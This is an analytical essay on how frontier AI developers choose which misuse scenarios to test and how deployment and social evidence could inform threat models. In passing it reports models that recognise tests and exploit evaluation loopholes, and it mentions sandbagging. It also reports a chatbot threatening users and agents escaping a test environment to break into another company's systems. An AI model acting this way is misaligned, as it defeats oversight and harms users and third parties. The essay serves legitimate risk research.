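# Using evidence about the societal impacts of AI in frontier risk assessment

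## How developers decide which misuse scenarios to test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. Before releasing one, a company usually carries out a frontier risk assessment, in which its staff try to work out whether the model could help someone cause very large and sudden harm, such as mass deaths, and what the company should do if it could. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests on some of the same models. Much of this work concerns misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm.

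Many developers now publish a framework that describes how they decide which misuse scenarios to test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to align its practices with Californian and European rules.

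These frameworks rely on conditional commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls them "if-then" commitments: if a model passes a certain level of capability, the company applies certain safeguards. Whether the company applies safeguards therefore depends heavily on which capabilities it decided to look for. Companies base that decision mostly on expert judgement about what models might be able to do. They could also draw on deployment evidence, which covers how people use released AI systems and what results from that use, and on what historians and criminologists know about people who try to cause mass harm.

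### From a feared harm to a monitored release

A risk assessment starts with choosing which harms to assess. In older industries, this is a formal stage of risk management, with standards for how to do it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compared those standards with what AI companies do and found that the methods for anticipating misuse are immature. Researchers have published many taxonomies of harm, but according to the paper, most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. When a scenario is missing from a company's list, outsiders often can't tell whether the company considered and rejected it or never thought of it.

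Next, developers have to turn the harm into a threat model, a description of who would cause it, by what steps, with what resources and against what target. If the worry is that terrorists might use AI to make a weapon, the threat model must specify an attacker, such as one person with a science degree, little money and no accomplices, and trace that person's steps from the first idea to the attack. Developers make most of their assumptions about human behaviour at this stage, and these tend to persist because the later stages are built on them.

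Testers then build capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do, which they usually run before release and without real users. Some are sets of expert-level questions, while others give the model a long task in a simulated environment. CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation, has ten such challenges. Each evaluation represents a step in the threat model, so a high score matters only to the extent that the step was holding attackers back.

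The company compares the results with a capability threshold, the level at which it has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. The results are often ambiguous, and companies have acted on what their tests fail to exclude. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. If a company acts whenever it cannot rule out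 a dangerous capability, it will eventually have to act as models improve, whatever attackers are doing. Erring in this direction may well be right, but it does not establish how much danger the models pose.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside summary by an AI policy research institute, describes the safeguards Anthropic promises at its chemical and biological thresholds regardless of what competitors do: classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, access controls, and security measures. Inadequate safeguards can delay a release. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei delayed a new model by six weeks in November 2026 and wrote that the company had found its misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models require.

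How much the safeguards matter is clear from a set of trials that appears in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges, under the settings that different kinds of user get. For users without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For vetted security teams that defend their own systems, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. For vetted teams that simulate attacks for a living, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same throughout; the difference lay in who Anthropic took the user to be. (The trials show how the safeguards treat one benchmark's prompts, which is some way short of showing how they would fare against a patient attacker.)

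Anthropic continues to monitor for misuse after release. Help Net Security reports that the company generally requires organisations in its vetted programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for cyber misuse. The version history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan for the wider system, in which slower classifiers review conversations afterwards and staff fix newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

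Developers should use what they learn from monitoring to revise which harms they test for. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to describe capability evaluations and evaluations of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, along with their results. Other evidence is included "as appropriate", so the company may include usage data or case reports of misuse in a risk assessment but does not have to.

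### What the companies have put on their lists

Anthropic has four thresholds in version 3.4, two of which cover misuse involving chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel weapons covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The threshold for novel weapons covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The other two thresholds cover the automation of research and AI systems that sabotage the institutions relying on them. Cyber misuse has no threshold of its own, although Anthropic takes it seriously enough to run the elaborate access scheme described above.

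The policy gives little justification for this list. Anthropic says it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and by catastrophic it means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves the criteria for choosing threat models to the Risk Reports. It does explain one choice of test. Automated research could be dangerous in energy, robotics or weapons development, but Anthropic evaluates only research on AI, partly because that is easier to assess. The same document assigns "other concerns" to the company's usage policy and its societal impacts research, so on paper that research falls outside the policy on catastrophic risk.

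OpenAI states its criteria more explicitly. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 revision, lists five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a capability has to meet all five, and that the areas that do are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, though the last is not mainly about misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic losses would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also keeps a set of Research Categories for areas where it thinks severe harm is possible but the criteria are not met. The Decoder mentions autonomous replication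 and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test.

Four of OpenAI's criteria are claims about the world. Whether a harm is plausible depends on whether people would attempt it and could complete the steps. Whether it is net new depends on what they could already do without the model. The "measurable" criterion concerns the state of the tests, so a harm could be plausible, severe, net new and irreversible and still miss the tracked list because nobody has built a decent evaluation for it. OpenAI says its Research Categories exist so that it can develop the missing threat models and tests, but a list drawn up this way will still lean towards harms that a capability evaluation can measure.

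The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers three areas of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company justifies these areas by working backwards from severe harm. It looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm, then defines the minimum capability a model would need to contribute.

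Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include biological and chemical weapons in their frameworks for catastrophic risks. They differ over hacking, for which Anthropic sets no threshold, and over manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, while Google DeepMind added its own version. Researchers still dispute that category, and critics see gaps in all three lists. The companies build similar models and sell them to similar customers, so the differences probably come from their judgements about what belongs in such a framework rather than from the threats they face. Outside evidence might narrow these differences in judgement.

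### Uplift and marginal risk

A capability score is of little use for judging danger until someone compares it with what people could do anyway. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Marginal risk extends that comparison to society. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues popularized the term in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk models with downloadable weights add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search, and found that most studies of misuse had not done enough to answer the question.

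An example with invented numbers shows the difference between uplift and marginal risk. Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 4 succeed. Another 100 similar novices also have an AI assistant, and 6 succeed. The uplift is two percentage points. Suppose also that ten people per decade attempt an attack of about this difficulty, and that each success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths per decade are 10 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 400 without the assistant and 10 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 600 with it, so the marginal risk is 200 deaths per decade.

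If we estimate from the historical record that there will be one attempt per decade instead of ten, the marginal risk falls to 20 expected deaths. If the assistant makes the project look feasible and twenty people try it instead of ten, expected deaths come to 1,200 and the marginal risk to 800. The model's capability and the result of the experiment on novices are the same in each case, so the 40-fold difference between the lowest and highest figures comes entirely from the base rate of attempts and whether AI changes it. Real risk calculations have many more terms, but they have the same problem.

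The choice of baseline is also a problem. Anthropic uses the phrase "marginal risk analysis" for a different comparison from Kapoor's as well, in arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. If a rival's assistant also enables 6 in 100 novices to complete the task, then Anthropic's adds nothing in this sense, while AI as a whole still adds two percentage points over textbooks and search. Anthropic seems aware that this argument is tempting, and requires its board and a separate oversight trust to approve the Risk Report when the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. For novel weapons, its baseline is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date prevents the baseline from rising each year as dangerous help becomes ordinary.

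### Three layers of evaluation

In this field, the idea that a safety evaluation should cover the people around a model as well as the model itself comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), in which Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three layers of evaluation. They borrowed from system safety, a branch of engineering that grew up when checking parts one at a time stopped working for complicated systems in which software and people interact. Those interactions can cause an accident even when no single part has failed.

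Weidinger and colleagues illustrated their three layers of evaluation with misinformation. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, an evaluator studies people using the system to find out whether they believe those statements, which depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the application labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, an evaluator examines the effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which depend in part on whether a society has institutions that check facts. Weidinger and colleagues did not rank the layers, and they expected the boundaries to blur. For instance, when an expert tries to talk a model into misbehaving, the exercise tests the model's capability, but how much effort the expert needs is a matter of human interaction.

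The paper covers harms of every size, including stereotypes and factual errors, but its approach also applies fairly easily to catastrophic misuse. At the capability level, the question is whether a model can answer a dangerous question correctly. At the human interaction level, it is whether a frightened, distracted or incompetent person could act on the answer. At the systemic level, it is how many people would try, and whether shopkeepers, police or doctors would stop them or limit the damage.

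In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues called capability evaluation the main approach to safety evaluation and judged it critical but insufficient. That description still fits how developers evaluate catastrophic misuse. A Risk Report must contain capability evaluations, and OpenAI selects categories for its tracked list based on measurability. Developers give the human interaction layer some coverage, mainly through trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model. They address the systemic layer mostly through assumptions in their threat models.

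Bengio and colleagues give a newer reason for caution about relying on capability tests. They report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Evidence from the other layers does not fix a faulty capability test, but some of it comes from real use, where the model has no test to recognise.

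### Five places where social evidence can enter a threat model

The three layers are too coarse for drafting a threat model. It helps to break the model into factual claims about five things: the actor, the task the actor attempts, the step that stops most attempts, the tools available without AI, and the size of the harm. Anthropic's misuse thresholds show that a company may commit itself to a lot or a little on each.

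| Claim in the threat model | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Task | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | The whole course from design to use |
| Step that stops most attempts | Unstated | Recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
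| Tools available without the model | Unstated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Size of the harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The entries for novel weapons are recent. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, gave a moderately resourced team with expert backing as its example of an actor, required harm far beyond that of COVID-19, and included neither a limiting step nor a baseline in the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern" and discussed the change again in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The new wording is better because evidence could show it to be wrong. If teams of this kind turned out to fail for lack of money or patience, and seldom for lack of a world-leading specialist, the threshold would focus on the wrong step. The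 revision also shows how much a threshold can change within three months when a developer describes the people involved differently.

The threshold for known biological agents leaves more undecided. It centers on a novice who seeks help with such an agent, a scenario that recurs throughout the debate.

The threat model assumes an actor with some scientific education, a wish to kill many people, and no expert friends. Historical studies can check whether people who attempted mass harm fit this description by looking at how much training they had, whether they worked alone, and how long they kept trying. If most had much less or much more skill than the test assumes, then an experiment on undergraduates measures how much AI helps a kind of person who rarely attempts mass harm. AI might also lead new kinds of people to attempt it, and case reports of recent misuse would be better evidence of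 that than historical studies.

Records of how people use AI for ordinary laboratory work or other unfamiliar projects might show, for example, that they ask what went wrong, or ask for a plan and then ask again when it fails, rather than asking the well-formed, exam-style questions an evaluator may imagine a novice asking. An evaluation made of exam questions would miss any help the model gives with these other requests. It could also overrate the model if real novices' questions are too muddled to get the answers an expert tester can draw out.

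The choice of which misuse scenarios to test depends partly on which step stops most attempts. A novice planning a biological attack could fail because he lacks knowledge, materials or practical skill, because he confides in someone who calls the police, or because he loses interest. These call for different tests, and some cannot sensibly be tested on a model at all. If most would-be attackers give up before they reach any technical difficulty, a model that answers technical questions very well would add little risk, while one that keeps a discouraged person going might add a good deal, and this risk would be missed by testing the model only on biology questions. Failed plots are the natural evidence of where attempts stop, though the plots on the public record are mostly those that somebody detected.

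The baseline consists of the tools a novice has without the model, such as libraries, search engines and perhaps a university course. By 2026 he probably also has several AI systems from other companies, so the baseline depends heavily on its date. Experiments that give volunteers these tools but not the model measure the baseline most directly. Usage records also help, since they show which tools people actually use. A source that no novice finds or understands should not count toward the baseline, even if it is available.

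The threat model needs to estimate roughly how many people the novice would hurt if the attack succeeded. One reader could take "serious potential for catastrophic damage" to mean dozens of deaths and another could take it to mean millions. OpenAI's figure of thousands is more specific. Records of past attacks and outbreaks help bound this number, as does experience of how quickly health services notice and respond. This evidence might suggest that a successful attack by a novice would be a local tragedy well short of the developer's own definition of catastrophe. The scenario would then deserve attention under another policy, and the developer could focus its tests for catastrophic misuse on a more skilled actor.

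## Arguments about whether present harms predict catastrophic ones

Checking a threat model against records of past attacks, or of how people use AI today, makes sense only if those records help predict future harms, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Some hold a continuity view and expect catastrophes to come about in much the same way as the harms already on record, through careless companies, weak institutions and malicious people with better tools. Others hold a discontinuity view, on which the worst outcomes depend on capabilities that models have only just gained or do not yet have. If they are right, records of fraud and faulty products are poor preparation for those outcomes, and a developer has little reason to consult deployment evidence when choosing its tests.

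### Harm from institutions as well as models

The empirical case for continuity between present and catastrophic harms begins with accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took a well-known 2016 list of technical safety problems and looked for real failures that fit its descriptions. One was the death of a woman struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Journalists concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators also found that the operator had been looking at a phone during the trip, and that Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but had come to rely on it too heavily to react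 in time.

The paper's other main case is a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, in which a Houston hospital invested $62 million over five years. Because privacy law blocked access to patient records, the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. A test written from the old guidelines would probably have missed the problem.

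Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should validate safety problems "through inductive reasoning" from real cases. I think their cases support a narrower claim than continuity between present and catastrophic harms. They picked a few failures to match a list, so the cases can't show how common institutional causes are. The users in each case also wanted the system to work, whereas a deliberate attacker doesn't, and even a company with an excellent safety culture may have such an attacker as a customer. The cases are still relevant to misuse because they show that a safeguard can exist on paper without operating, and that a developer may learn this only from records of what happened in practice.

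In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit both the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

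An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, turns this approach into a procedure in which risk managers begin with an anticipated harm, map the people, organisations and technology that could jointly produce it, and only then decide where to intervene. The essay argues that "if-then" frameworks work in the opposite direction, positing a hazard in the model and then deriving a path from it to some harm. This criticism draws on *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which objects to treating safety as a property of the model. The essay uses the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The recovery effort treated the broken levee as the hazard and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed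 to the deaths.

Even when many things contribute to a harm, one of them may be much the easiest to fix and so still the best place to spend money. Supporters of model-level safeguards argue roughly this, since a developer can change one model and the change reaches everyone who might misuse it. The two approaches are also closer than the essay suggests. Google DeepMind's framework already starts from severe harm, though it covers only the model's part in it, while the essay would include suppliers, hospitals and police as well. And because the essay refers to anticipated harms, a risk manager could follow its whole procedure for a catastrophe that has never happened, even while thinking present harms are a poor guide to it.

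### What earlier technologies suggest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use the history of technology to argue for continuity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI transforming society slowly, which they consider the median outcome, and recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. A review in Jotwell, a journal about new legal scholarship, concludes from their argument that safety laws written this early would aim at the wrong targets.

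Slow adoption of AI does little to prevent misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise around it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They base their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Their main precedent is software security. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for people who reported flaws. Free automated tools have been finding vulnerabilities on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders have used them better than attackers have, because defenders know their own systems.

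The two extend the argument to biology. An attacker who gets information from a model still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, and governments can tighten checks at those steps whether or not AI is involved. Both writers prefer these checks to restricting models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones and restrictions would have to keep getting more severe to remain effective.

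The software precedent is limited because it involved damage that society could absorb while it learned, and the shopping sites came back. An attack on the scale of COVID-19, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, would leave far less room to learn from failure. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. Still, Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". This forecast concerns defences that few countries have had to test against a capable attacker, at least in biology.

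Their critics dispute the analogy itself. Derek Thompson, to whom the 2026 essay replies, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its capabilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee. A forum reply, *AI is not normal technology*, largely grants the argument about slow change in the labour market but treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, on forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will. Much of the continuity view depends on the presumption that AI will run into familiar limits. A wrong prediction about persuasion weakens that presumption, though it is not direct evidence about pathogens.

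### How small harms could accumulate

Present harms might also accumulate into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. This is a far higher threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, brings about the catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions erodes society's resilience until a trigger, which can be modest, causes an irreversible collapse.

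She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through a network and grows as other parts react, until at some threshold the whole system tips into a different state. For example, a small trading error can set off automated responses across a financial market, and if one power station fails, the failure can cascade through a grid. Her main illustration is an imagined 2040 in which propaganda, insecure household devices, new forms of bioterrorism, mass surveillance and unemployment all make one another worse. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

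The scenario shows that such a route is coherent, but its likelihood remains open, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. Her comparison with climate change also exposes a measurement problem. Climate scientists can measure atmospheric carbon dioxide and estimate how much warming it will cause, but nobody has a comparable measure of institutional strength. Societies also recover from some shocks, as her diagram of the accumulative path allows. A rising number of AI-assisted scams might be a step towards collapse, or it might lead banks to improve their checks.

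A more modest version of the argument applies to misuse, and risk assessors could use it now. The damage an attack does depends on the condition of the society it hits. An outbreak will probably kill more people where many distrust health officials, so evidence that AI erodes such trust belongs in a threat model's estimate of harm. Assessors can include it without believing in civilisational collapse. OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be instantaneous or irremediable tends to keep slow erosion off its list of risks, but OpenAI can still consider erosion when it estimates how bad a sudden attack would be.

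### Acting before the evidence arrives

Those who distrust past data often begin with timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems gain capabilities rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma by itself doesn't favour either choice. It supports early action only if waiting would do much more harm than adopting the wrong measures, as it might when the risk is an event that kills thousands of people at once.

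Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the available evidence is skewed as well as late. Researchers study what they can measure, and companies publish what suits them. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Records of past harms also leave out unprecedented ones. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth launch.

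In 2024, several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly on the ground that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In response, Casper and colleagues compare these calls for evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

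Evidence-based policy has more serious defenders than that comparison implies. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Nelson and Narayanan, argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt highly committal measures. There is a good case for this, because a restriction based on a mistaken theory of how attacks happen takes useful tools away from harmless users and may leave the real danger in place. If attackers fail mostly for lack of materials, for instance, screening suppliers might achieve more than restricting the model, and it would also stop attackers who never use AI. The paper also calls for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, and for a blueprint of which policies should follow under which conditions. People who disagree about when the evidence will come could at least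 agree in advance on what to do if it does.

Casper and colleagues object that these proposals are too vague to act on and that the article did not disclose five authors' industry affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair but does not address the argument. Their distinction between two kinds of regulation is more helpful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring risk assessments or reports on how people use a released model. Poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information.

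Much of the dispute over which misuse tests to run goes away if a high standard of evidence applies only to committal measures. A capability evaluation takes money and staff time, but it produces information and restricts nobody until the company acts on the result. The absence of past catastrophes is therefore a weak reason to skip a test. Evidence about people matters more when a model passes the test and the company has to decide on a committal measure, such as delaying the model or withholding it from users who have legitimate work to do.

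### What a clean record can rule out

The *Challenger* example has a simple statistical form. Suppose that every trial, such as a launch, carries the same chance p of disaster, and that the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit that a clean record places on p at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance equal to 5%:

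(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For nine launches it gives 33%, and solving the equation exactly gives 28%, so *Challenger*'s record was compatible with losing more than one launch in four.

For AI, it is easier to treat catastrophes as events that occur at some steady rate. Three years without one then give an upper bound of 3/3, or about one catastrophe a year. Counting in months doesn't lower the bound, because 36 months without a catastrophe give 3/36 per month, which is again one a year. Counting users doesn't lower it either. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each person's weekly use counted as a trial, there would be billions of safe trials and the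 bound per trial would be tiny, but multiplying it by the billions of trials in the coming year would give the same annual bound. Lowering the bound to one catastrophe per century from the record alone would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

The bound of one catastrophe a year is the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, not a likely rate. A rate of one in a thousand years would also almost always produce three years without a catastrophe, so anyone who believes the lower rate must be relying on other evidence. One obvious source is the period before modern AI. If AI has changed little about who attempts mass harm and why they fail, an analyst can add those earlier years to the record, and 60 years without a catastrophe would lower the bound to one in 20 years. If AI has changed these things, the earlier years aren't comparable and the analyst has only three. The argument about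 continuity is therefore largely about how many years n should include.

Even the bound of one a year assumes that the danger stays constant, which is hard to believe when the models keep changing. Suppose instead that the rate of catastrophe doubles every year, starting at r. Over three years the expected number of catastrophes is r + 2r + 4r = 7r. A clean record limits this total to about 3, so r could be as high as 3/7, or 0.43. The rate in the fourth year would be 8r, or about 3.4. The same three quiet years that seemed to limit us to one catastrophe a year now allow more than three in the next year alone. In the extreme case, a new model removes the step that had stopped every previous attacker. There are then no trials of the new situation, and the record sets no limit at all. (Safeguards may improve faster than capabilities, in which case the error runs the other way and the simple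 bound is too pessimistic.)

The assumption that trials are independent is also doubtful. Many people use the same few models, so someone finding a way around a safeguard can raise the risk in a very large number of trials at once.

Analysts can address part of the problem by counting more common events, such as attempts, partial successes and near misses. Fifty failed attempts are much more informative than zero catastrophes because they show where people got stuck. But estimating a rate of catastrophe from them still requires assumptions about the steps nobody completed, and a new capability may change those steps. Before *Challenger*'s tenth launch, the engineers had evidence from safety warnings as well as nine successes, and a count of successes left the warnings out. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on a clean record, but it gives little reason to avoid studying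 how a system behaves in use.

### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Even perfect data would not settle all of this dispute. In September 2026, after leaders of frontier AI companies had published warnings of risks as severe as human extinction, Domino and Weedon (2026) asked in *Who Is AI Risk For?* what AI was already doing to people and their rights. They argue that every taxonomy of risk reflects somebody's choices about what to name and measure, and that technical vocabulary hides those choices. In their view, people who think of risk as something inside a model will leave it to the companies and their technical experts, and will think less about who is accountable and what victims are owed.

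Domino and Weedon illustrate this with two events from the summer. In June, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to a newly released model. Officials feared that a possible way around the model's safeguards could unlock offensive cyber capabilities. The government gave no clear standard of evidence and eventually lifted the restrictions. A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but described several human design decisions that contributed to the incident.

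The claim that human decisions contributed to the break-in is factual, and it supports Raji and Dobbe better than their own cases do because it concerns a frontier developer rather than a car company. The break-in was still an accident, though, and not misuse. No incident report could settle the separate claim that AI's effects on people's rights today deserve more attention, relative to imagined catastrophes, than they now get. Two people might agree that a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it while other people are suffering harm now.

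Disagreements about whether present harms will lead to catastrophe are easy to confuse with disagreements about which harms matter most. Kasirzadeh recalls an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that, unlike his own concerns, those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's social harms, were not "existentially serious". He may have been predicting that social harms will not grow into existential ones, which the accumulative hypothesis disputes. He may also have been ranking the harms by importance, and a person could accept the prediction but reject the ranking.

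Researchers who disagree in print can still work together on the facts. Bommasani, Casper, Kapoor and Kasirzadeh all belonged to the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which states the evidence dilemma and makes no specific policy recommendations. But Bengio and colleagues had to choose which facts to cover, and they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. One reason they gave was that other bodies would cover the broader concerns, but this is the kind of choice Domino and Weedon want people to notice.

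Several of the factual questions can be investigated. Kapoor and Narayanan assume that a lack of practical skill still stops novices who have a capable model to help them, and trials with volunteers can test this. Records of real attacks can show whether defenders are keeping up with attackers. But I know of no good way to find out how close a society is to one of Kasirzadeh's thresholds.

The forum post *Societal impacts research has no timeline* argues that research on AI's social effects is more urgent if AI transforms society very soon, because there will be less time to adapt. It addresses people in AI safety who expect such a transformation and therefore see the research as a luxury for slower times. The argument is explicitly about futures in which AI goes well, so it does not show that the research would help prevent a catastrophe. To do that, the research would have to correct threat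 models quickly enough to change what developers test. A ten-year study of public trust might well come too late, but histories of past attackers already exist, and a developer's records of how people use its models grow daily.

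## Records of how people use AI systems

The companies that run AI assistants hold a record of most of what their users ask, but they can't simply read it. The conversations contain personal and business secrets, some would distress a reviewer, and users send millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al.), which Anthropic published in December 2024, addresses these problems with a system in which a language model reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic has based later studies of its users on this approach, and OpenAI has used its own automated pipeline to study ChatGPT.

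### From conversations to patterns

Clio first extracts "facets", or attributes, from each conversation. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user wanted, Clio uses a model. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user pasted in a quiz question about the American colonists' complaints against England. The model summarised this as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about colonial history.

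Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For a large sample, k can be many thousands. The algorithm grouped the quiz question with other multiple-choice questions on history and politics.

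Next, a model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description. Thousands of groups are too many to make sense of at once, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, again by combining k-means with a model's judgement. The history quizzes come under multiple-choice questions on any subject, which come under help with academic work. Analysts can browse the hierarchy from the top down, or look at a map of the groups coloured by another facet, such as language.

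Clio removes private information in several steps. It instructs the model to leave private details out of both the conversation summaries and the group descriptions. It also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model deletes any group description that still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the methods that provide one are hard to apply to free text, so the evidence that Clio protects privacy comes largely from tests like this one.

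### What Clio can and cannot find

The paper bases its overview of general use on one million conversations from the free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, sampled over about a week in October 2024. More than 10% of the conversations were about web and mobile app development.

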